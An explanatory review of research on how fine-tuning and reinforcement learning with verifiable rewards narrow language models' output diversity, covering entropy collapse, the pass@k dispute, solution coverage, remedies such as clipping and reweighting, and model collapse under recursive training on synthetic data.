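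In a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of persona-question combinations produced the same answer every time. A real person would also be fairly consistent, but the six demographic facts in a persona describe thousands of people who disagree with each other.

The same study compared tuned models with their base models on five simple targets. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. In OLMo 2, it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. It did not rise in a version of Qwen2.5 that was instead trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, which had a distance of 0.17.

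Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of the tuning. They took the difference between the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) before and after tuning, and added 0%, 25% and so on up to 125% of it to the base model. For OLMo 2, the distance rose from 0.24 with none of the SFT update to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125%. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so tuning must do more than put the model in a context that sounds like an assistant. The base models were also imperfect samplers, which is consistent with Fortier and colleagues' view that tuning amplifies an existing tendency.

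### Larger models

Springer and colleagues found that larger models write more varied stories than smaller ones before tuning, but less varied stories after it. They had base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another model then labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character, and the researchers used the average entropy of these labels to measure variety. The results confirmed a pattern first seen in 2025 on the benchmark NoveltyBench.

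Springer and colleagues attribute the fall in diversity to how well large models imitate. If the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning are narrow, a model that fits them more closely will give narrower answers too. In their training runs, models that were better at predicting held-out examples wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more examples.

The runs give less support to an effect of model size itself. After SFT, entropy was 6.86 at 0.6 billion parameters, 6.64 at 1 billion and 6.88 at 2.5 billion. The evidence for a steady decline with size comes from the released Qwen and Llama models, whose developers may not have tuned every size in the same way.

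Better prompts did not remove the gap between base and tuned models, but they may be more effective in larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger commercial models as in their smaller versions.

### Models that are more varied than people

Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people rather than with base models, and found both too little and too much variety in the models' answers. They measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For answers with shares $p_i$ it is $\sum_i p_i^2$, so an even split between two options gives 0.5 and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.82. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1, which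 Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion, means that the model's answers are more varied than people's.

They tested four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys, where each prompt described a demographic group. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. On programming problems, both Gemma models gave less varied answers than people did, but both Qwen models gave more varied ones, with ratios as low as 0.74.

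The over-dispersion in programming may partly reflect mistakes. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to follow the programming language's grammar.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. A little training could first move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the ratio of Qwen3.5-2B rose to 2.22 before it came back down. On the programming problems, the medians moved towards 1, some from above and others from below.

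They also proved why enough data must work. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ the model's and $C$ the collision probability, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The KL divergence is the model's excess log loss, so a model whose log loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has a collision probability within 0.1 of the human one. But a model can match the human collision probability and still have a log loss far above the minimum. If 80% of people say yes and 80% of a model's answers are no, the collision ratio is exactly 1, so a good ratio alone does not prove that a model represents a population well.

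Springer and colleagues found that more SFT examples made output less varied. Their result is consistent with this one, because in both cases SFT moved the model towards the variety of its examples. The survey examples came from thousands of people who disagreed, while typical SFT data for assistants is much more uniform.

### Training methods that keep variety

Broader examples are not always available, so Springer and colleagues developed a method that lets a model learn from narrow ones without copying their narrowness. It works in three steps:

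1. During pretraining, a separate model adds short tags to each passage that give its topic, location, characters and similar features. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
2. During SFT, every example answer also gets tags, but the training ignores how well the model predicts them. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags, while its own choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining.
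3. In use, the model first generates tags at random and then an answer that fits them.

For the model with 2.5 billion parameters, this raised the entropy of story features from 6.88 to 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap to an ordinary base model, which scored 8.56. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. Developers can't add the method to a finished base model, because the tags have to be there from the start. A model with 1 billion parameters that was trained with the tags only during SFT reached an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at the size of commercial systems.

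Other methods have produced smaller or more specialised gains. Wu and Farnia generated ten continuations for each opening and gave more weight to the unusual ones, raising OLMo's score on their measure from 366 to 377. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and reworded the question for each simulated survey respondent, bringing the combined answers 21% closer to the real ones. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of correct answer on demand, which preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

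Most of these gains are in embedding distance or in another model's labels, and a method can do well on such measures while its outputs remain similar in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined creative writing by models trained to preserve diversity and found that their stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. An early diagnosis was that the preference signal seemed to favour these patterns slightly and training amplified them.

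## Experiments on reinforcement learning for reasoning

The reinforcement learning stages of Olmo 3 changed the embedding distance between its answers by only a few per cent, and the RL-Zero models kept most of their base model's diversity. Experiments that track diversity update by update during RLVR, or that count distinct solutions instead of comparing embeddings, often find much larger losses. Researchers disagree about how much these losses limit what a model can do.

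### One step of RLVR

Most of the experiments use GRPO or a close variant. In each step, the current model writes a group of answers, usually 8 or 16, to each problem in a batch. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which applies to every token in the answer. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The updated model then writes the answers for the next step.

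If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The algorithm usually makes several small updates with the same batch, and clipping limits them. Once a token's probability has risen to 1.2 times its value at sampling, or fallen to 0.8 times, the update stops moving it further in that direction. The upper limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. A token that starts at 1% stops at about 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach the limit, which would be 108%.

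This procedure can reduce its own exploration. Because every correct answer earns the same reward, training does nothing to preserve a method that happens to be missing from the samples. As the answers become more alike, more groups are entirely right or entirely wrong, so the model learns from fewer problems. In a run reported in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the share of problems with at least seven right answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64% during training.

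### Falling entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The average entropy of the next token dropped sharply at the start and then kept sinking towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

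Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which tokens it rewards. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, distinguish four cases:

| | The token was likely | The token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| It appears in a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| It appears in a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so training mostly rewards tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues express this with an approximation for the change in entropy:

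$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\; \pi(a)A(a)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$, $A(a)$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the size of the update. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which is why entropy kept falling. Hao and colleagues agree with this explanation of the overall fall, but found that the formula poorly predicts changes in entropy at individual positions. In three models, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.04 to 0.08 with the actual changes, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position.

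Cui and colleagues also found that one simple curve fits accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$ over a whole run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Cui and colleagues model accuracy as $b - ae^H$, where $H$ is entropy and $e^H$ is the effective number of next tokens. Accuracy therefore rises linearly as that number falls. With invented values of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, accuracy would be 25% at an entropy of 0.6, 47% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. Because entropy can't fall below zero, $b - a$ would be a ceiling on accuracy, and one could predict it early in training. They conclude that the model improves by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left.

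The fit alone can't show that gains in accuracy require a loss of entropy. Any two quantities that change fast at first and then level off together will lie close to a smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still rises.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (November 2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below that level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, kept rising and ended above that of a model trained without the bonus.

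Entropy also predicted performance poorly across their training runs. Its rank correlation with average accuracy was between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics tests, −0.89 on a programming test and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. But its correlation with pass@64 was between 0.46 and 0.59 on three of the mathematics tests. Entropy thus seems more closely related to how much a model gains from repeated tries than to how often a single try succeeds. This fits the strong correlation that Jin and colleagues found between entropy and the diversity of answers.

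The two sets of results are compatible, because Cui and colleagues claim their relation only for runs without an intervention to maintain entropy. The relation does not hold under their own remedies, one of which kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did and reached higher accuracy.

The comparison in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) supports the same conclusion. A method that drove entropy close to zero early in training still scored 61% on the MATH500 test with a 3-billion-parameter model and 71% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently do better.

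### Runaway entropy

Entropy can also rise too much. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy stopped improving.

The extra entropy did not reflect a wider search for solutions. Early in training, high-entropy positions often held words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can mark a change of direction. By steps 80 to 200, they mostly held stock connectives such as "so" and "let".

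Most of the rise came from answers with negative advantages. Penalising a likely token spreads its probability over alternatives, many of which are no better. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the group's average reward with a quantile. With their setting of 0.4, the model learns only from right answers when at most 60% of its answers to a problem are right, and only from wrong answers otherwise. Entropy stayed stable and single-try accuracy kept rising, although about 80% of the model's answers had an advantage of zero and so did not contribute to its training.

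Entropy can collapse and then explode in the same training run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few processors, lists this pattern as a failure to watch for.

### The pass@k dispute

If RLVR narrows a model's answers, repeated sampling should bring smaller gains after training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with a single try, but their base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 tries on one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version.

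Lucky guesses explain little of this result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where passing all the tests by chance is nearly impossible. The gap remained when they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, so lower entropy was only part of the cause.

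Yue and colleagues infer that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already find, but adds no new ones. As further evidence, they show that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised its success rate at every number of tries.

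An invented example with ten problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls:

| Problems | Base: success per try | Base: pass@100 | Trained: success per try | Trained: pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy | 40% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 hard | 3% | 95.2% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 very hard | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5% | 99.4% |
| Average of all 10 | 21.2% | 88.2% | 45.5% | 63.7% |

After training, pass@1 more than doubles, mainly because the model solves the easy problems more reliably. Pass@100 falls by about 24 points because the model has nearly stopped solving the four hard problems. The base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at k = 6. The trained model has also learned to solve a problem that the base model could almost never solve, though this is not visible in the average.

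Chen and colleagues argue in their June 2026 paper that this happens in practice. A model with success rate $p$ on a problem solves it within $k$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1/8, this is almost exactly 1 at $k = 256$. So if one answer in a group of eight is right, the problem probably has little left to add to pass@256. Further training on it can't raise pass@256 much but still concentrates the model's answers, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining.

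In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Part of that gain could be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 tries even without any training. A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, using a reward of −1 for wrong answers so that these problems still produced a training signal. Pass@256 on the harder tests then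 rose above the base model's. Evidently, a model can become able to solve more problems just by learning which wrong answers to avoid.

The two papers agree on the measurements but disagree about what a falling average implies. Chen and colleagues have the better argument, because the average can fall even when there are real gains on some problems. Their experiments cover only one model and one training set, so it is unclear how common such gains are.

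### Counting solutions

Pass@k can't show whether a model has lost alternative ways of solving a problem that it still solves. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this with Countdown, a puzzle in which one must reach a target by using each of three or four given numbers once. A program can list every solution, so one can calculate the share of them that a model finds, which Zhou and Li call coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 puzzles:

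| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage fell by 67% from step 50 to step 275. The final model still found slightly more solutions than the base model, but the base model is a poor baseline because it rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. Coverage also fell on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, from 56% to 29%. In a separate run with GRPO, coverage fell by 43% while pass@1 more than tripled.

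Most of the loss of diversity happened before the first arithmetic operator in a solution. Zhou and Li took valid solutions and compared the probabilities that an early and a late checkpoint assigned to each token. The late checkpoint's probabilities were typically lower by a factor of about 90 up to the first operator and about 1.3 after it.

The model could still complete many solutions that it no longer started on its own. When Zhou and Li supplied only a first number and operator, the share of answers that completed a solution from that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model had used 28 openings at step 50 that never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When given one of these openings, the model at step 275 completed a solution 53% of the time, about as often as at step 50.

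Asking the late model for a different method raised coverage only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Mixing some of its weights with those from step 50 raised coverage to 15.2% without reducing accuracy. Drawing half the answers from each of these two checkpoints raised it to 21.1%, but cut pass@1 from 27.8% to 16.1%.

Solutions to ordinary mathematics problems also begin in fewer ways after RLVR. In one problem, the task is to work out how many cookies Henry baked last year from what happened to this year's batch. A Qwen base model worked backwards from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, the model did so in none of 64 answers and nearly always set up the same equation. Across six tests, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%, but this had not yet reduced the share of problems the model solved within 64 tries (pass@64), which stayed at about 75%.

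Narrowing also depends on the training before RLVR. Olmo 3 first went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. RLVR then left the entropy of the first calculation close to its level after fine-tuning and raised pass@64 from 78% to 83%. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning on eight solutions per puzzle gave 77% coverage, compared with 47% for one solution per puzzle.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, extend this kind of count to five types of problem, including graph colouring, programming and algebra. For each correct answer, a program also identifies which solution it is. The measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of solution $c$ among the correct answers, it equals $1 - \sum_c q_c^2$, or one minus the collision probability. Unlike pass@k or a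 simple count of distinct solutions, it doesn't rise merely because a model is right more often.

With Qwen2.5-3B, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and the five types of problem. The model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

Leading commercial models also concentrate on few solutions. Eight answers from GPT-5.6 Sol to a graph colouring problem were all correct but contained 1.16 different colourings on average. This can't show that RLVR caused the concentration, because there is no earlier checkpoint to compare the model with.

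### Strategy collapse and late crashes

Losing output diversity may eventually make accuracy collapse as well. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report that accuracy in Qwen and Phi models rose and then suddenly crashed under five versions of RLVR, two of which included a penalty for departing from a reference model.

Huang and colleagues count two answers as the same strategy if rewarding one makes the other more likely and if updates on other answers affect both in similar ways. Strategies defined this way roughly matched the solution methods that people would recognise. Huang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about step size and answer length, RLVR concentrates nearly all probability on one strategy per problem. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies across a test set to reach a given accuracy, and they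 attribute the crashes to the conflict between this requirement and the concentration.

The theory may not explain every crash. One reliable method is enough to solve a single problem every time, so the explanation depends heavily on the second theorem. Long runs can also level off without crashing, as Cui and colleagues' runs did. Crashes can have other causes too. In one run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. At the same time, answers began to hit the length limit, and the share stating a final answer in the required format fell from 95% to 1%.

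Huang and colleagues had another model suggest different methods for each training problem and added a penalty to stop any one method from dominating. Accuracy improved by up to 13.4 points in the Qwen models and 11.5 in the Phi models, without a crash.

### Comparing the controls

**Asymmetric clipping** raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase, so unlikely tokens in correct answers can gain more probability from each batch. Jin and colleagues found that raising the allowed increase from 20% to 28% stopped entropy from falling. Allowing larger decreases had the opposite effect, because it let training make unlikely tokens even less likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that both limits affect entropy even when rewards are random and there is nothing to learn. Some of the entropy loss in ordinary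 runs may therefore come from the clipping rule.

Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their method Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of documentation for the training software verl, gives the accuracy of each method in per cent:

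| Method | AIME 2024, 7B model | MATH-500, 7B model | AIME 2024, 32B model | MATH-500, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.2 | 78.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Higher upper limit | 18.1 | 79.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 80.4 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 22.6 | 80.8 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

The gains are small for the smaller model and large for the larger one on the harder test. Raising the upper limit alone gave mixed results. Clip-Cov doesn't guarantee stability, since accuracy crashed to 0.2% while it was in use.

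**Reweighting positive examples** means giving right answers less weight than wrong ones in training. Hao and colleagues found that training only on right answers made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on wrong answers kept it high. Chen and colleagues found that training without reweighting lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, to 9.8 points below the base model's. Giving right answers less weight reduced the drop to 3.9 points.

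**Choosing when and where to train** recovers more. Chen and colleagues combined reweighting with stopping early, with skipping problems that the model already solves at least six times out of eight, or with a rule that gives each problem a weight according to how much it can still add to pass@k:

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
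| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Reweighting, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Reweighting, 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Reweighting, skipping easy problems | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Reweighting, weighted problems | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Stopping early requires nothing extra and keeps most of the gain in pass@1. The weighting rule restores pass@256 to the base model's level but lowers pass@1 by one to two points.

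**Entropy bonuses** are less dependable. A fixed bonus is hard to tune because a large one raises entropy sharply and a small one has no effect, so Jin and colleagues used one that switches on and off. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes increasing the advantage of tokens at uncertain positions. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up collapse, since these tokens also produce the largest changes in entropy, and a larger advantage amplifies those changes whether they raise or lower it. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

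**Outcome-level exploration bonuses** reward rare solutions instead of uncertain words, so a model can't earn them merely by making its phrasing more random. Inverse probability scaling and UCPO both use such bonuses, and both found more solutions than GRPO in their developers' tests. These methods require a rule for deciding which answers count as the same outcome. In mathematics, comparing final answers isn't enough, because all correct solutions have the same final answer and only the wrong ones differ.

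d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward alone and store one correct example of each solution the first time the model finds it. The model then keeps practising all stored solutions equally often, even those that it has stopped producing. In a comparison on the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, this gave higher accuracy and more varied solutions than eight alternatives, including UCPO. The advantage over ordinary training also held for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

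### Sharpening and new ability

AI systems' achievements in late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that RLVR only sharpens existing ability. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new.

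The proof shows that a trained system can produce something new to specialists, but it does not show that reinforcement learning gave the system that ability. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, how much of the training was RLVR, whether it used any of the controls above, or how the base model would do on the same problem. Without a comparison with the base model, the proof can't settle what RLVR adds.

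The distinction between sharpening and new ability also becomes less clear for long arguments. If a proof requires 100 decisions and a base model makes each one correctly half the time, it would complete the proof about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Training that raises the chance of a correct decision to 99% at each step would raise the success rate to 37%. One could call this sharpening, because the base model could already make each decision correctly, but no feasible amount of sampling from the base model would have found the proof. The pass@k comparisons of Yue and colleagues provide little evidence about such cases, because they used at most about a thousand tries on problems with known answers.

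A new proof also does not show that a model has kept its variety, because the model can give the same original construction every time someone asks. Similarly, the Countdown model trained with PPO became more accurate while it stopped using some openings that it could still complete.

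## Experiments that train models on model-written data

RLVR trains a model on its own answers within a single run. Models can also learn more slowly from earlier models' output, when people publish generated text and images and developers collect them from the web to train new models. Researchers imitate this process by training a model, generating a dataset with it, training another model on that dataset, and repeating. They call each round a generation, and their main concern is model collapse, the loss of rare cases and then of quality.

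### Why rare cases vanish first

A dataset of 1,000 stories might include one about a lighthouse keeper. Even a perfect model, which writes each kind of story with a probability equal to its share of the dataset, has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of writing 1,000 new stories without a lighthouse keeper in any of them. The next model, trained on those new stories, can't learn that stories about lighthouse keepers exist. For a kind that makes up 100 of the 1,000 stories, the chance of vanishing in one round is less than one in $10^{45}$.

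A story that occurs only once has about a 37% chance of being missed, however large the dataset is, but more examples improve the odds of survival. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a kind of story with $\lambda$ examples in the original data survives $k$ generations with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. Over ten generations, this minimum is about 10% for one example, 63% for ten and more than 99.99% for a hundred.

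*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if nothing interrupts the loop of training on model-written stories, it is certain that only one kind of story will eventually remain. It also shows that each kind's chance of being the last one left equals its original share of the stories.

### The Gaussian case

With numbers instead of stories, one can calculate the loss exactly. Let the model be a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each generation takes three steps:

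1. Draw $n$ numbers from the current curve, whose variance is $\sigma^2$.
2. Set the new mean to the average of these numbers.
3. Set the new variance to their average squared distance from the new mean.

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the curve that makes the sample most probable. Measured from the old mean, the numbers have an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$ in expectation. Measured from their own average, the figure is smaller by the squared gap between the two means, which is $\sigma^2/n$ in expectation. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/n$, and after $t$ generations

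$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. With $n = 10{,}000$, 99% is left.

The 37% is an average over many runs, pulled up by a few in which the variance happened to grow. In a typical run, only about 13% is left. Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ in step 3 removes the shrinkage on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with certainty. This happens because random percentage changes compound, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. With this correction, a typical run keeps about 36% after 100 generations. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) recommends correcting biased estimates only to slow collapse.

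### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of repeatedly training models on model-written text, using OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it read every 64-token block of the training text and write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset. They measured performance by perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) on real articles, where higher is worse. Without any of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

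Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. This made each dataset less varied than random samples from the same model would have been, and probably contributed to the loss of diversity.

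Researchers had already seen similar effects in image models. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes how Alemohammad and colleagues compared three loops: training on generated images only, adding generated images to a fixed set of real ones, and adding fresh real images in every round. Only the loop with fresh real images avoided degradation. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) adds that the group's sampling method mattered, since favouring high-quality images reduced diversity.

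### Replacing data and accumulating it

Old web pages remain online when a new model comes out, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared training loops that accumulate data with loops that replace it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. Error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

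More data alone did not explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the stories with increasingly large synthetic collections, error still rose, though more slowly. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment measured drift from earlier models' writing rather than human writing.

The simplest case, estimating an average, explains why keeping old data helps. Suppose that the first estimate has a squared error of 1 unit and that every later batch scatters around the latest estimate. With replacement, each generation adds another full unit. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so it shifts the estimate by only $1/i$ of its random error and adds $1/i^2$ units:

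| Generations | Replace | Replace, with a dataset that grows by one batch each time | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

The limit of 1.64 is $\pi^2/6$. Accumulation also preserves variance. The Gaussian loop with batches of 100 keeps 98.4% of its variance indefinitely, according to a formula from Kazdan and colleagues that is restated in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026).

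In the table, the accumulating model still ends with 64% more squared error than the first model, which was trained only on real data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes this as mitigating collapse rather than preventing it. Rare features can also disappear before the error levels off. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated images of faces, error kept rising slowly. The generated faces still varied in gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

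### Why researchers disagree about accumulation

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing real and synthetic data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. This seems to contradict the results on accumulation, but the two sides start from different assumptions:

| | Work that finds collapse | Work that finds limited damage |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Discarded, or mixed with flawed data | Kept |
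| Dataset size | Often fixed | Growing |
| Flaws in the synthetic data | Persist | Shrink as the models improve |
| Meaning of collapse | Any loss compared with real data alone, or loss of variety | Error that grows without limit |

In *Strong Model Collapse*, the flaws in the synthetic data matter most. For example, if 10% of the data come from a source whose average is 1 too high, the average of the whole dataset stays 0.1 too high however much data one collects. The error can shrink towards zero if better models keep replacing that source.

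Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe how two groups interpreted one result in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues trained the face generator StyleGAN2 on a growing mixture of real and generated images. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it, because the error had stopped rising.

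Dataset size determines how long collapse takes. In the Gaussian loop with replacement, the variance eventually falls to zero if the sample size is fixed at 100. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value. For the loop with kinds of story, Schaeffer and colleagues show that the expected number of generations until one kind remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. For a dataset of all public text, total collapse would take trillions of generations. This estimate is reassuring only about total collapse, since a phrase that occurs once can vanish in the first generation.

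### How much real data is enough

Developers usually can't tell which parts of their data a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse a Gaussian loop with this difficulty. All old data stay in the pool, and each round adds an unlabelled batch that is partly real and partly synthetic. Let $f_t$ be the real share of the batch in round $t$, $n_t$ its size and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool afterwards. The model converges to the truth if and only if

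$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} f_t\, \frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is new real data. With batches of equal size, $n_t/N_{t+1}$ falls roughly as $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so any constant, nonzero share of real data in each batch is enough. That share may even shrink to zero if it falls as slowly as $1/\ln t$, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ is too fast.
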